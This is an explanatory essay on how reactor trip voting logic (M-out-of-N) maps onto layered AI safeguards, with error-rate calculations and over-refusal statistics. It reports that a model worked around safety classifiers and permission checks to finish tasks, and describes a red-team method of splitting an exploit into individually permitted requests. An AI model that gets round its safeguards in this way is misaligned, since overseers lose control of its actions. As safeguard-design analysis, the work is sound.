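# Voting logic for AI safeguards: balancing false blocks against missed harms

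## How reactor protection systems vote, and what corresponds in an AI system

A reactor protection system shuts down a nuclear reactor when conditions in the plant leave their safe limits. Engineers call this shutdown a trip. Several redundant detectors, called channels, measure the same condition. Each channel signals whether a trip is needed, and the system trips the reactor when enough channels signal that it is. Voting logic is the rule that sets how many are enough.

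The voting rule matters because the system can fail in two ways. A demand is a case in which the plant needs the trip, and a missed trip is a failure to trip on a demand. A spurious trip is a trip without a demand, which stops the reactor and loses production unnecessarily. If one vote is enough, a single channel that votes by mistake can cause a spurious trip, and if every channel has to agree, a single channel that fails to vote can cause a missed trip.

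AI developers face the same problem when they surround a language model with several safeguards, or layers, each of which can flag a request, an answer or an action. They have to decide how many layers must flag something before it is blocked. Blocking legitimate work is a false block, which corresponds to a spurious trip, and letting a harmful request through is a missed harm, which corresponds to a missed trip. Engineers in the nuclear and process industries have a precise notation for this choice, and much but not all of it carries over to AI.

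### One pressure signal through a Westinghouse plant

*Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) examined how the protection systems of US Westinghouse reactors performed from 1984 through 1995. The study modelled a plant with four coolant loops, which earlier generic analyses had used to represent most Westinghouse designs. The plant's protection system has four parts in a row: the instrument channels, a logic cabinet with two separate sets of logic called trains, two trip breakers, and the control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they drop into the core.

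One example is the signal for high pressure in the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces this signal from end to end. Four transmitters measure the pressure, one for each channel. Each channel has its own cable routes, equipment rack and power source, so a fault in one is less likely to spread to another.

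In every channel, an electronic switch called the bistable compares the measured pressure with a fixed setpoint of 2385 pounds per square inch, about 164 bar. As long as the pressure stays below the setpoint, the bistable supplies a voltage to one relay in train A and one in train B. When the pressure exceeds the setpoint, the voltage goes to zero, both relays drop out, and one contact opens in the logic of each train. The trip breaker stays closed because current still reaches its holding coil through the remaining contacts. Once a second channel opens its contacts too, no path remains for the current, so the coil loses power and the breaker opens.

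Train A opens breaker A and train B opens breaker B. The breakers are in series on the line that feeds the rod drives, so opening either one cuts power to all the drives, and the rods fall into the core.

One system thus votes differently at different stages. A shutdown requires two of the four pressure channels to agree, but only one of the two trains and one of the two breakers. The sensor vote guards against both false alarms and failure to act. One transmitter that reads falsely high does not stop the plant, and two dead transmitters do not prevent a shutdown, because two good ones remain. The breaker stage guards only against failure to act. A breaker that sticks closed does no harm as long as the other one opens, but if a single breaker coil loses power for any reason, including a botched test, every rod drops.

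According to Eide and colleagues, the shutdown fails if three of the four channels give no signal, both trains fail to act, both breakers stay closed, or too many rods stick on the way down. They estimate the chance of failure at about 2 in 100,000 demands when no operator steps in.

The logic cabinet also runs more than one count. A second signal in the model of Eide and colleagues, which compares the temperature of the water entering and leaving the reactor, has its own four channels and its own two-out-of-four vote. Both signals protect against a control rod that withdraws when it should not, and either vote can trip the reactor without the other. A high pressure reading in one channel and a high temperature reading in another do not add up to two votes. (Some other signals use a different count.)

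### M-out-of-N, and which faults each rule survives

The standard shorthand for such rules is MooN, short for "M out of N". An MooN rule trips when at least M of N channels vote to trip. The pressure channels above are 2oo4 and the breakers are 1oo2. M always counts votes to trip, whereas everyday phrases such as "two out of three must pass" count passes.

Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), a consultancy's short paper on safety instrumented systems in the process industry, explains the common voting rules using electrical switches. Current flows while all is well, and the plant shuts down when the current stops. Two switches in series form a 1oo2 arrangement, because opening either one stops the current. Two switches in parallel form a 2oo2 arrangement, because both must open to stop it. For 2oo3, each of three switches has two contacts. The designer wires the contacts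 as three parallel pairs, one for each possible pair of switches, and connects the pairs in series. Opening any two switches then breaks one of the pairs and stops the current.

A switch can fail with its contacts welded shut, so that it never votes to trip, or with its wiring broken, so that it always does. Process engineers call the first failure dangerous and the second safe. But Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, a set of university lecture slides, that a spurious activation can also create a hazard, as when an airbag inflates while someone is driving.

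| Rule | One channel can never vote to trip | One channel votes to trip without cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | Missed trip at the next demand | Spurious trip |
| 1oo2 | No missed trip: the other channel suffices | Spurious trip |
| 2oo2 | Missed trip at the next demand | No spurious trip: the other channel stays quiet |
| 2oo3 | No missed trip: the other two suffice | No spurious trip: the other two stay quiet |

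With two channels, a designer has to choose which kind of fault the system can tolerate. With a third channel, the system can tolerate a first fault of either kind, but after that it can tolerate only one kind. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a textbook on these calculations, describes how a 2oo3 circuit behaves after one unit fails. If the failed unit is stuck voting to trip, one more vote is enough to cause a trip, so the two working channels behave as 1oo2. If it is stuck voting against a trip, both working channels must vote to trip, so they behave as 2oo2.

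An MooN rule tolerates N − M channels that cannot vote to trip and M − 1 channels that vote without cause. Lundteigen and Rausand tabulate both numbers for the usual rules. The two numbers always add up to N − 1, so for a fixed number of channels, raising M by one lets the rule tolerate one more false vote but one fewer channel that cannot vote. A 1oo4 rule tolerates three channels that cannot vote but no false votes, and a 3oo4 rule tolerates one channel that cannot vote and two false votes. The Westinghouse pressure channels use 2oo4, so they tolerate two channels that cannot vote or one false vote.

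All this assumes that the votes are counted correctly. Diagrams usually show the voter as a box behind the channels. Analog Devices' *Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture*, a chip maker's blog post, argues that this box would be a single point of failure that defeats the redundancy, and redraws it as two switches, either of which cuts the power. The Westinghouse design addresses the same problem with two trains that each count all four channels. In an AI service, the voter may be a few lines of code that collect the verdicts, and adding more layers does not protect against a bug in that code.

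### The mirror rule

When there is no demand, a system that trips on M of N votes avoids a spurious trip only if at most M − 1 channels vote to trip by mistake. At least N − M + 1 channels must therefore stay quiet.

*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives the example of a plant that shuts down when at least two of its five sensors call for it (2oo5). Two false readings would shut the plant down without cause, which is called a spurious trip, so at least four sensors (5 − 2 + 1) must stay quiet to prevent one. The system is therefore 2oo5 for shutting down and 4oo5 for avoiding spurious trips. Ye found that a commonly used technical report gave the wrong spurious-trip formula for 2oo4 because it did not account for 2oo4 becoming 3oo4 when the aim is to avoid spurious trips.

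N − M + 1 quiet channels prevent a trip whether or not the plant needs one. If it does, the result is a missed trip. For 2oo4 the number is three, so three of the four channels have to fail before the Westinghouse pressure signal is lost. For 2oo3, it takes two votes to cause a trip and two quiet channels to prevent one. These two numbers are equal whenever M is a bare majority of an odd number of channels, as in 2oo3 and 3oo5, and differ under every other rule.

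### The layers of an AI system

Detectors for language models come in four main kinds. The first is the model itself, which its developer trains to decline harmful requests, and a refusal counts as a vote to block. An input classifier is a separate model that scores the user's request, and an output classifier scores the answer. When the model works as an agent, running code, browsing or using other tools, a monitor can also check its actions. The classifiers and the monitor produce scores, and a score becomes a vote when it passes a threshold, much as a pressure becomes a vote when it passes the setpoint.

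Developers combine these kinds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, on the preparation of its GPT-6 Astra model for release in 2026, describes protection against cyber abuse that layers trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Offline detection works outside the live exchange, so it has no vote on the current request, though it may lead to measures against a user later.

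Anthropic guards its Claude models with Constitutional Classifiers, one on the input and one on the output, which it trains on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips that reviews how the large laboratories screen their traffic, summarises this design. It also reports that OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool use in Astra's external deployment, which takes significant computing power. That monitor can also produce both false blocks and missed harms. According to Fast Company Middle East, OpenAI said its checks can stop activity that may be unauthorised and can also pause legitimate work.

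The simplest way to combine the layers is to block a request if any layer flags it. With N layers, this is a 1ooN rule. It still blocks a harmful request if N − 1 layers miss it, but it also blocks a harmless request if a single layer flags it. *Exstill* cites figures for Anthropic's classifiers that changed as one would expect from adding layers that can each block. In Anthropic's evaluation, the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (prompts written to get around the model's refusals) fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The size of each change depends on the quality of the classifiers as well as on the rule.

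The opposite arrangement, NooN, blocks only if all N layers flag a problem. It tolerates up to N − 1 false flags, but if one layer misses the harm, the request goes through. The same logic applies whenever one detector has to confirm another, though few developers would describe their safeguards this way. Judging by the description in *Exstill*, OpenAI's screen against biological misuse on the GPT-5 thinking models works like this. A fast classifier first picks out the relevant topics, and a reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the response. The screen blocks a response only if both flag it, so it is effectively 2oo2.

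But the main model can also refuse on its own. The system therefore blocks if the model refuses or if both parts of the screen vote to block, which makes it a 2oo2 pair inside a 1oo2 rule. The Westinghouse plant also nests its votes, with a two-out-of-four vote feeding a one-out-of-two stage.

A model's trained refusal is hard to include in a voting scheme that requires more than one vote to block an answer. Suppose a developer applies 2oo3 voting to the refusal, an input classifier and an output classifier. The model declines a harmless chemistry question, and neither classifier flags it. One vote is too few to block the answer, but there is no answer to send because the model did not write one. Unless the developer passes the question to another model or rephrases it and asks again, the refusal works as a veto, and the developer can apply voting only to the layers outside the model.

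Timing also tends to make AI safeguards 1ooN. A reactor's four pressure transmitters report at the same time, but an input classifier can give its verdict before the model has written anything, while an output classifier needs some text to judge. If the first objection stops the exchange, the later layers never vote, and the system is 1ooN whatever its designers intended. To require two objections, designers have to let a request proceed after one layer has objected and hold back the answer until the other layers have finished.

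Some systems average detector scores instead of counting votes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which presents a more efficient successor to Anthropic's first design, describes a probe, a lightweight detector that reads the model's internal activity as it writes. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system decides based on the average of the two scores. MooN notation cannot express this rule. Suppose two detectors each vote to block when their own score is above zero, and the system blocks when the average is above zero. Scores of +3 and −1 then lead to a block, while scores of +1 and −3 do not. Exactly one detector votes to block in each case, so no value of M gives both results. Averaging takes account of each detector's confidence, which a vote count discards.

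### Approvals and objections

People who write rules for AI systems often think in terms of approvals. For example, an action may go ahead if two of the three reviewers approve it. In MooN voting, M is the number of objections needed to block, so an approval rule has to be converted. If every layer gives a verdict, requiring A approvals from N layers means blocking at N − A + 1 objections, because that many objections leave only A − 1 approvals.

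With three layers, requiring unanimous approval is 1oo3, the strictest rule, and requiring a single approval is 3oo3, the most lenient. Requiring two approvals is 2oo3. Here the number is the same whether one counts approvals or votes to block, so it is easy to miss that an approval rule has to be converted into this notation. With four layers, requiring three approvals is 2oo4, and writing it as 3oo4 would let an action through on two approvals, one fewer than the policy requires.

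The formula is the mirror rule again, because approving is the same as not voting to trip. The Westinghouse channels work by approval. Each bistable holds its voltage as long as the pressure is acceptable, and the reactor keeps running only while at least three of the four do so. A missing signal counts as a vote to trip, even when the cause is a loss of power to the channel. US design rules require this kind of behaviour. Under Criterion 23, as the NRC paraphrases it, a protection system must fail into a safe state, or another state demonstrated to be acceptable, if it loses energy or becomes disconnected.

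Counting objections and counting approvals give the same result only while every layer returns a verdict. If one of three layers under a 2oo3 rule crashes, the same written policy has different effects depending on which the software counts. If it counts objections, the crashed layer sends none, so both remaining layers must object to block the traffic. The rule has become 2oo2, and it fails open because the missing verdict counts in favour of the traffic. If the software still requires two approvals, both remaining layers must approve, so either can block the traffic alone. The rule has become 1oo2, and it fails closed because the missing verdict counts against the traffic.

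### Measuring pressure and judging meaning

A reactor channel measures a physical quantity, while an AI layer judges what a text or an action means. Four pressure transmitters measure the same pressure in the same unit, so if they disagree, at least one is wrong. An input classifier and an output classifier evaluate different things, so they can disagree and both be right, as when someone asks a dangerous question and the model gives a harmless answer. In this respect, the layers are more like the Westinghouse plant's separate pressure and temperature signals, either of which can trip the reactor alone, than like the four channels of a single signal.

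False votes also usually have a different cause in an AI system. The faults in the table above are broken parts, but an AI classifier usually votes falsely while working as built. Lundteigen and Rausand list a similar source of spurious trips in detectors, such as a flame detector that responds to reflected sunlight or a welder's flame. In the same way, a classifier may flag a nurse who asks about the lethal dose of a drug because she uses many of the same words as a poisoner.

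A technician can check a pressure channel by raising a test signal until the bistable trips, then comparing the reading with 2385. To check a classifier in the same way, the developer first needs a set of requests, and people have to decide the right verdict for each one.

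## Defining harmful requests, missed harms and false blocks, and what each costs

The developer has to define what the layers evaluate, what makes it harmful and what a block does before anyone can decide the right verdict for a request. These choices determine what counts as a missed harm or a false block, so they also affect the error rates.

### The unit of judgement

A pressure channel compares the current pressure with its setpoint, but an AI layer can judge a single message, a conversation, an agent's action, or everything an account has done for a month. The same conduct can be harmless when judged one message at a time and harmful when judged over a whole conversation or month.

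Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, describes a test by a contractor, Trajectory Labs. The contractor spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 produce working attacks on known software vulnerabilities, and reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split the job into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as a bug fix or an explanation of a type of vulnerability. They never showed the model the target, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. Four of the ten ended in a working attack, each time with help from a second, weaker model. The safeguards made no error in these ten cases if each message is judged separately, but they missed at least four harms if each project is judged as a whole.

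Agents make the problem more common because they work in many small steps. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 2* lists steps, such as retrieving a paper, writing a script and querying a database, that may each be unobjectionable but unsafe when combined. It argues that overseers should follow the agent's plan as it changes.

A layer has more evidence when it judges a larger unit, such as a conversation or an account. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails, which are separate models or services that screen a language model's traffic, and found that they judged conversations more reliably than single requests. But the verdict on a larger unit comes later, when some of the harm may already have happened. A wrong verdict also does more damage, because a false block on an account stops all of a user's work, whereas one on a message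 loses a single answer.

The error rate also depends on the unit being counted. Suppose a layer has a 1% chance of blocking each benign message, independently of the others. About 18% of benign 20-message conversations will then have at least one false block. If the same chance applies to each of an agent's actions, about 87% of benign 200-action runs will have at least one, which can make the agent useless even if the rate is tolerable for a chat service.

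### Writing down what counts as a demand

The Westinghouse designers could define when a high-pressure trip was needed with a number, 2385 pounds per square inch, but an AI developer needs a written policy to define harmful requests, and it can be long. Kang and colleagues collected more than 150 official policies from eight domains, including finance, law and cybersecurity, and extracted over 400 risk categories and 1,000 rules. They had language models with weak safety training write examples that break a given rule, then produced safe counterparts on the same topic. These pairs can be used to test whether a guardrail responds to the harm or only to the topic.

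Whether a block counts as an error depends on how the policy is worded. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which it considers more often an attacker's technique. It acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to search compiled programs, but its system card describes false positives as uses "the classifier is not intended to block". By that standard, blocking a researcher with an innocent reason is not a false block, because Anthropic intended it. A developer could therefore lower its false-block rate by widening the policy, without helping any users. To measure how much legitimate work its safeguards prevent, a developer also has to count the work that the policy blocks on purpose.

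Partial answers also need a grading rule. In one of Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1 declined to name a drug dose for injection but then described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and flags many such answers for their procedural detail, even when they discourage drug use. A health service that gives drug users the same advice might count them as successes.

### What a block does

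A reactor trip is always meant to insert the control rods and stop the nuclear reaction, but an AI developer has to choose what the system does when a classifier flags a request. The system can return no answer. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 instead passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the classifier flags a benign request by mistake, the user then loses only the difference in quality between the two models.

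Stopping an agent is not always safe. If a monitor halts an agent halfway through moving a database, the data may be in a worse state than if the agent had never started. The protected state may then have to include undoing the last steps or holding the agent until a person has reviewed the situation.

### The two error rates

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) define the rate of missed harms as the probability that a guardrail accepts an output given that it is harmful, and the rate of false blocks as the probability that it rejects an output given that it is safe. They work for Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails, and its product is among those they test.

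For a system that judges requests, the missed-harm rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of benign requests it blocks. Whether a case is a missed harm can depend on whether the developer counts requests or outputs. If a harmful question gets through and the model gives a harmless answer, the system has missed a harmful request, but no harmful output has reached the user.

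Both rates should describe the whole system. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from public tests to six models in August 2026. Two judge models from other companies classified each reply, and Jordan counted it as a refusal only if both agreed that it was one. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Claude Opus 5 itself refused 59.7% of the prompts, the lowest share of the six. But Anthropic's classifier stopped another 34.6% before the model could finish an answer, so only about 6% were neither refused nor blocked. Counting only the model's own refusals would greatly overestimate how much harm gets through.

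### Random faults and recurring misjudgements

Plant engineers count missed trips per demand, just as AI developers count missed harms per harmful request. But the two fields use different units for spurious trips and false blocks. Ye calculates the spurious trip rate from how often each channel fails, in failures per million hours. A plant with a single channel that fails this way once in a million hours would trip spuriously about once in 114 years, however many readings the channel takes in that time. After a technician repairs the fault, the same conditions no longer trip the plant.

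An AI classifier does not wear out. If it blocks a nurse's question about a lethal dose because of the wording, it will probably block the next nurse who uses the same words, until the developer changes the classifier or its threshold. The number of false blocks therefore depends on what people ask and how often, so developers count them per benign request. (Some plant detectors misjudge in the same way, such as the flame detector that responds to sunlight.)

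To test how often refusals recur, Jordan took each prompt outside the harmful sets that a model had refused and gave it to the same model four more times in fresh conversations. For Opus 5, 30 of the 297 prompts with clear verdicts had mixed results, meaning at least one refusal and at least one answer. The share of mixed results ranged from 1.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This share depends heavily on how one counts replies that the judges disagree on, and the most permissive count gives 22% to 35%. Jordan concludes that a first refusal is usually stable, but that exceptions are common enough to matter.

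Because false blocks recur on similar requests, running the same thousand benign prompts every day gives little new information about the false-block rate, so a developer needs many different prompts. A toxicologist may also have a large share of her work requests blocked while most users never see a block. If false blocks were random, every user would lose about the same share of requests and could try again.

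### One layer and 10 million requests

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 benign ones. A single layer screens every request, and it misses 10% of the harmful ones and blocks 1% of the benign ones.

The layer catches 900 harmful requests and misses 100. It also blocks 99,990 benign requests, so only 900 of its 100,890 blocks, or about 0.9%, are correct.

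If b is the base rate, m the missed-harm rate and f the false-block rate, then:

share of blocks that are correct = b(1 − m) / (b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f)

The same layer gives very different results at other base rates:

| Share of requests that are harmful | Correct blocks per day | False blocks per day | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,500,000 | 50,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 99,000 | 47.6% |
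| 1 in 10,000 | 900 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | about 100,000 | 0.009% |

Many tests contain similar numbers of harmful and benign prompts, as in the top row. A layer that looks nearly perfect there can be wrong in 99% of its blocks once it screens real traffic. Catching all 1,000 harmful requests would only raise the share of correct blocks from 0.89% to 0.99%. For half the blocks to be correct, the false-block rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or 1 benign request in 11,000.

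Real systems produce numbers similar to the round ones in the example. *Exstill* reports that Anthropic's first classifiers raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. At 10 million requests a day, that would be 38,000 more refusals. If only 1,000 of the requests were harmful, at least 37,000 of those refusals would be false. The example's missed-harm rate of 10% is good compared with the guardrails that Kang and colleagues tested. The best of them caught about 90% of the harmful cybersecurity examples, but none caught more than about 56% of the harmful code-generation examples.

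### How often current models refuse benign requests

Researchers measure over-refusal with prompts that look dangerous but are safe, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The table gives Jordan's results for four such sets. It counts refusals written by the models. The bottom row also counts classifier blocks for Opus 5, the only model with a substantial number of them.

| Model | XSTest (250 prompts) | PHTest, benign part (2,027) | OR-Bench-Hard (1,319) | FalseReject (1,187) |
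|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 5.7% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 2.3% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 2.8% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.0% | 15.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 with classifier blocks | 1.6% | 4.8% | 23.6% | 28.7% |

None of these percentages applies directly to the running example, because the harder sets consist of prompts likely to provoke a refusal. If 1 benign request in 200 resembled the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a rate of 23.6% on those requests would produce about 12,000 false blocks a day.

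Anthropic reports far lower figures on its own test of benign prompts from 16 sensitive policy areas in seven languages. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of them through the programming interface and 0.47% in the consumer app. Fable 5.1 refused none through the interface and 0.34% in the app. These prompts must be easier for the models than OR-Bench-Hard, where Opus 5 itself refused 6.2%. But Anthropic also ran its test without the production classifiers, which accounted for about 74% of all refusals and blocks in Jordan's test of Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard. A system card can therefore show almost no over-refusal even when the model's users encounter a good deal of it.

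Scoring rules differ as well. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both direct and indirect refusals as over-refusal on OR-Bench and XSTest. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) counts a safe partial answer on FalseReject as a success. Searching replies for stock refusal phrases takes fewer resources than using judges, but Jordan found that it can overcount or undercount refusals. Over all the prompts, the phrase search gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from the judges, because that model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Opus 5's rate was only 7.0% by phrase search, compared with 11.5% from the judges, because it declines in a conversational tone.

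For XSTest, *Light Alignment* combines the two error rates into one "wrong rate", weighting refusals of benign prompts by 250/450 and compliance with harmful ones by 200/450, the shares of such prompts in the test. The layer in the running example would score 5.0%. A layer that missed 1% of harmful requests and blocked 8.2% of benign ones would score the same, although it would miss 10 harmful requests a day instead of 100 and block about 820,000 benign ones instead of 100,000. Developers therefore need to see both rates separately.

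Changes that reduce one error often increase the other. The safety instructions in Anthropic's consumer app raised the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 answered harmlessly from 94.67% to 99.53%, but with them it refused 0.34% of benign requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in its coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more benign ones.

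### What the errors cost

Ye lists three consequences of spurious trips in a plant. The plant loses production. People have to investigate the trip and restart the plant, which gives them more chances to make a dangerous mistake. And operators who no longer trust the system may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. IEC 61511, an international standard for safety systems in the process industry, requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function. Ye observes that engineers often ignore this requirement because the faults behind spurious trips count as "safe" failures.

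The seriousness of a missed harm depends on how much of the damage the answer makes possible. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra calls getting information out of a model one small step towards a biological attack. An attacker would still have to obtain materials and build, test and release the agent. One missed request in biology therefore slightly raises the probability of an enormous harm. If a model supplies a working attack on a hospital's software, the attacker has far fewer steps left.

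False blocks especially affect people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. Anthropic tested its classifiers on cybersecurity sessions that a grading model had labeled purely defensive, such as patching known vulnerabilities. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's or Sonnet 5's. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable, and that the classifiers will keep blocking some benign work.

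These rates can fall quickly. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's review of that model's system card, reports that Anthropic said its new classifiers would trigger 85% less often, and that the trigger rate on one benchmark fell from 42% to 5%. Some of that improvement may come from better classifiers, and some from the policy, which now permits searches of source code.

### Whether false blocks are a safety problem

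Arguably, false blocks are mainly a commercial matter. A refused request usually leaves the user where she was before she asked. She can rephrase it, try another service or apply for verified access, which Anthropic offers to life scientists and security professionals. The developer loses revenue and goodwill, and society loses some useful work, but nobody has received dangerous help. After a missed harm, by contrast, the developer cannot take the answer back.

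People who consider false blocks a safety problem can point to operators who bypass systems they distrust. Users of a hosted model usually cannot switch off its classifiers, but they can move to another model. Guerra's team at RAND found that models anyone can download and modify are comparable in capability to the leading hosted ones, and that removing their safeguards is trivial and cheap. Homeland Security Newswire warns that treating ordinary biomedical questions as suspicious would push research into less accountable channels.

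The model itself can also bypass safeguards. While monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. Anthropic does not say whether the blocks were false, but an agent that often meets false blocks has more occasions to try to work around them.

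The argument from migration is the weaker one. A benign researcher who switches to a downloaded model does not become dangerous by switching, and an attacker has reason to switch whether or not the hosted service blocks benign users. Neither RAND nor Homeland Security Newswire measures how many blocked users leave or what harm follows. However, migration does remove oversight of accidents, which matters most for agents that can act on their own.

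False blocks in cyber defence directly harm safety. If a classifier stops an engineer from patching a server, the server stays vulnerable to attackers. By contrast, a novelist who is blocked from asking about poisons loses an evening's work. A developer that counts both in the same false-block rate gives them equal weight.

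## Calculating the errors of each arrangement when layers fail independently

The single layer in the running example misses 10% of harmful requests and blocks 1% of benign ones. If the developer adds layers with the same two rates, the errors of the whole system depend on the voting rule and on whether the layers err on the same requests. The simplest assumption is that they err independently. Among harmful requests, a miss by one layer then does not change the probability of a miss by another, and the same holds for false votes to block among benign requests. Real layers are seldom independent, but the calculation gives a baseline that a developer can correct afterwards.

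### The binomial formulas

Let f be the chance that each layer flags a benign request. Under a 2oo3 rule, the system blocks the request if two or three layers flag it. The chance that two particular layers flag it and the third does not is f²(1 − f), and there are three ways to pick the two. All three flag it with probability f³. With f = 1%, the false-block rate is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

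For any MooN rule, the sum runs over every number of false votes that is large enough to block:

false-block rate = Σ C(N, k) · f^k · (1 − f)^(N − k), for k from M to N

The factor f^k is the chance that k particular layers all flag the request, and (1 − f)^(N − k) is the chance that none of the remaining layers do. C(N, k) = N!/(k!(N − k)!) is the number of ways to choose k layers out of N. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) gives the same sum for false alarms in a sensor network.

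A missed harm needs N − M + 1 quiet layers, by the mirror rule. If m is the chance that one layer misses a harmful request, then:

missed-harm rate = Σ C(N, k) · m^k · (1 − m)^(N − k), for k from N − M + 1 to N

If each layer misses 10% of harms, a 2oo3 arrangement misses a harm when at least two layers miss it, so its miss rate is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. A 2oo4 arrangement misses a harm when at least three layers miss it, so its miss rate is 4 × 0.1³ × 0.9 + 0.1⁴ = 0.37%.

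The table applies both formulas to the running example, with 1,000 harmful and 9,999,000 benign requests a day.

| Rule | Missed-harm rate | False-block rate | Missed harms per day | False blocks per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 10% | 1% | 100 | about 100,000 |
| 1oo2 | 1% | 1.99% | 10 | about 199,000 |
| 2oo2 | 19% | 0.01% | 190 | about 1,000 |
| 1oo3 | 0.1% | 2.97% | 1 | about 297,000 |
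| 2oo3 | 2.8% | 0.03% | 28 | about 3,000 |
| 2oo4 | 0.37% | 0.06% | about 4 | about 5,900 |

Moving from 2oo3 to 1oo2 catches 18 more harms a day but causes about 196,000 more false blocks, or nearly 11,000 for each additional harm caught. About a quarter of blocks are correct under 2oo3, compared with 0.5% under 1oo2.

### What each extra veto adds

Under a 1ooN rule, each added layer can only lower the missed-harm rate and raise the false-block rate. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) measured this with committees drawn from six language models, which judged whether 492 queries were correct. A committee accepted a query only if every member did, so one objection was enough to reject it, as in a 1ooN rule. Committees of four and five accepted few incorrect queries, but also fewer correct ones.

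Requiring every layer to vote for a block, or only one, becomes useless when N is large. *ConceptGuard* (2025) tested several rules on 134 signals read from inside a language model. A rule that required all 134 signals blocked no harmful prompts, and a rule that required only one was too sensitive for general use. The formula predicts this sensitivity, since 134 independent signals with a false-vote rate of 1% each would block about 74% of benign requests under the one-signal rule. A rule that required an intermediate number blocked 82.8% of jailbreaks, but also 41.2% of safe prompts.

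The false-block rate of a 1ooN rule hardly depends on the independence assumption. Leong (2026) notes in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* that this rate always lies between the highest single rate and the sum of all the rates. For two layers at 1% each, it is between 1% and 2%, however much their errors overlap. The missed-harm rate depends much more on independence. If each layer misses 10% of harmful requests, the combined rate is 1% when the layers err independently and 10% when they miss the same requests.

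An extra layer may also catch nothing new. Leong ran up to three further classifiers on 49 prompts optimised to get past a first classifier. The best single addition flagged 46, the best pair flagged 48, and all three together also flagged 48. Leong did not lower the classifiers' individual false-alarm rates to compensate for using several. To keep the combined false-block rate of three independent layers at 1%, a developer would have to lower each layer's rate to about 0.33%, and each would then miss more harmful prompts.

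### Why 2oo3 and 2oo4 can improve on both errors

Two layers cannot reduce both errors at once. In the table, 1oo2 cuts missed harms to a tenth but doubles false blocks, while 2oo2 cuts false blocks to a hundredth but almost doubles missed harms. One error rises in each arrangement because a mistake by either of the two layers is enough to cause it.

Under 2oo3, two layers have to err in the same direction on the same request, and for small error rates this is so unlikely that it outweighs there being three pairs of layers. As *Theoretical Bounds in Minimax Decentralized Hypothesis Testing* (2013) proves, the same polynomial gives both error rates under majority voting. For three layers it is 3x² − 2x³, where x is either the missed-harm rate or the false-block rate of one layer. The improvement over a single layer is:

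x − (3x² − 2x³) = x(1 − x)(1 − 2x)

This is positive whenever x is below one half. The gain is proportionally largest for layers that already have low error rates. In the running example, missed harms fall by a factor of 3.6 and false blocks by a factor of about 34.

Majority voting helps little when each layer's error rate is just under 50%. Three independent guardrails that each miss 44%, like the best one on Kang and colleagues' code-generation examples, would still miss 41% under 2oo3. When each layer's error rate is above 50%, majority voting increases the error rate, and adding voters does not help. *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2018) calls majority voting useless when detectors each miss half the malware or more, no matter how many detectors vote.

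A 2oo4 rule suits layers that miss a lot but seldom flag benign requests. It misses fewer harms than a single layer if each layer misses less than about 77% of them, and it blocks fewer benign requests if each layer falsely flags less than about 23%. Four of the guardrails that miss 44% would miss about 23% under this rule.

### The cost in computation and delay

Running three layers on every request takes three times as much computation as running one, and the four layers of 2oo4 take four times as much. The survey *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes the same drawback for malware detection, where several different detectors have to run in parallel.

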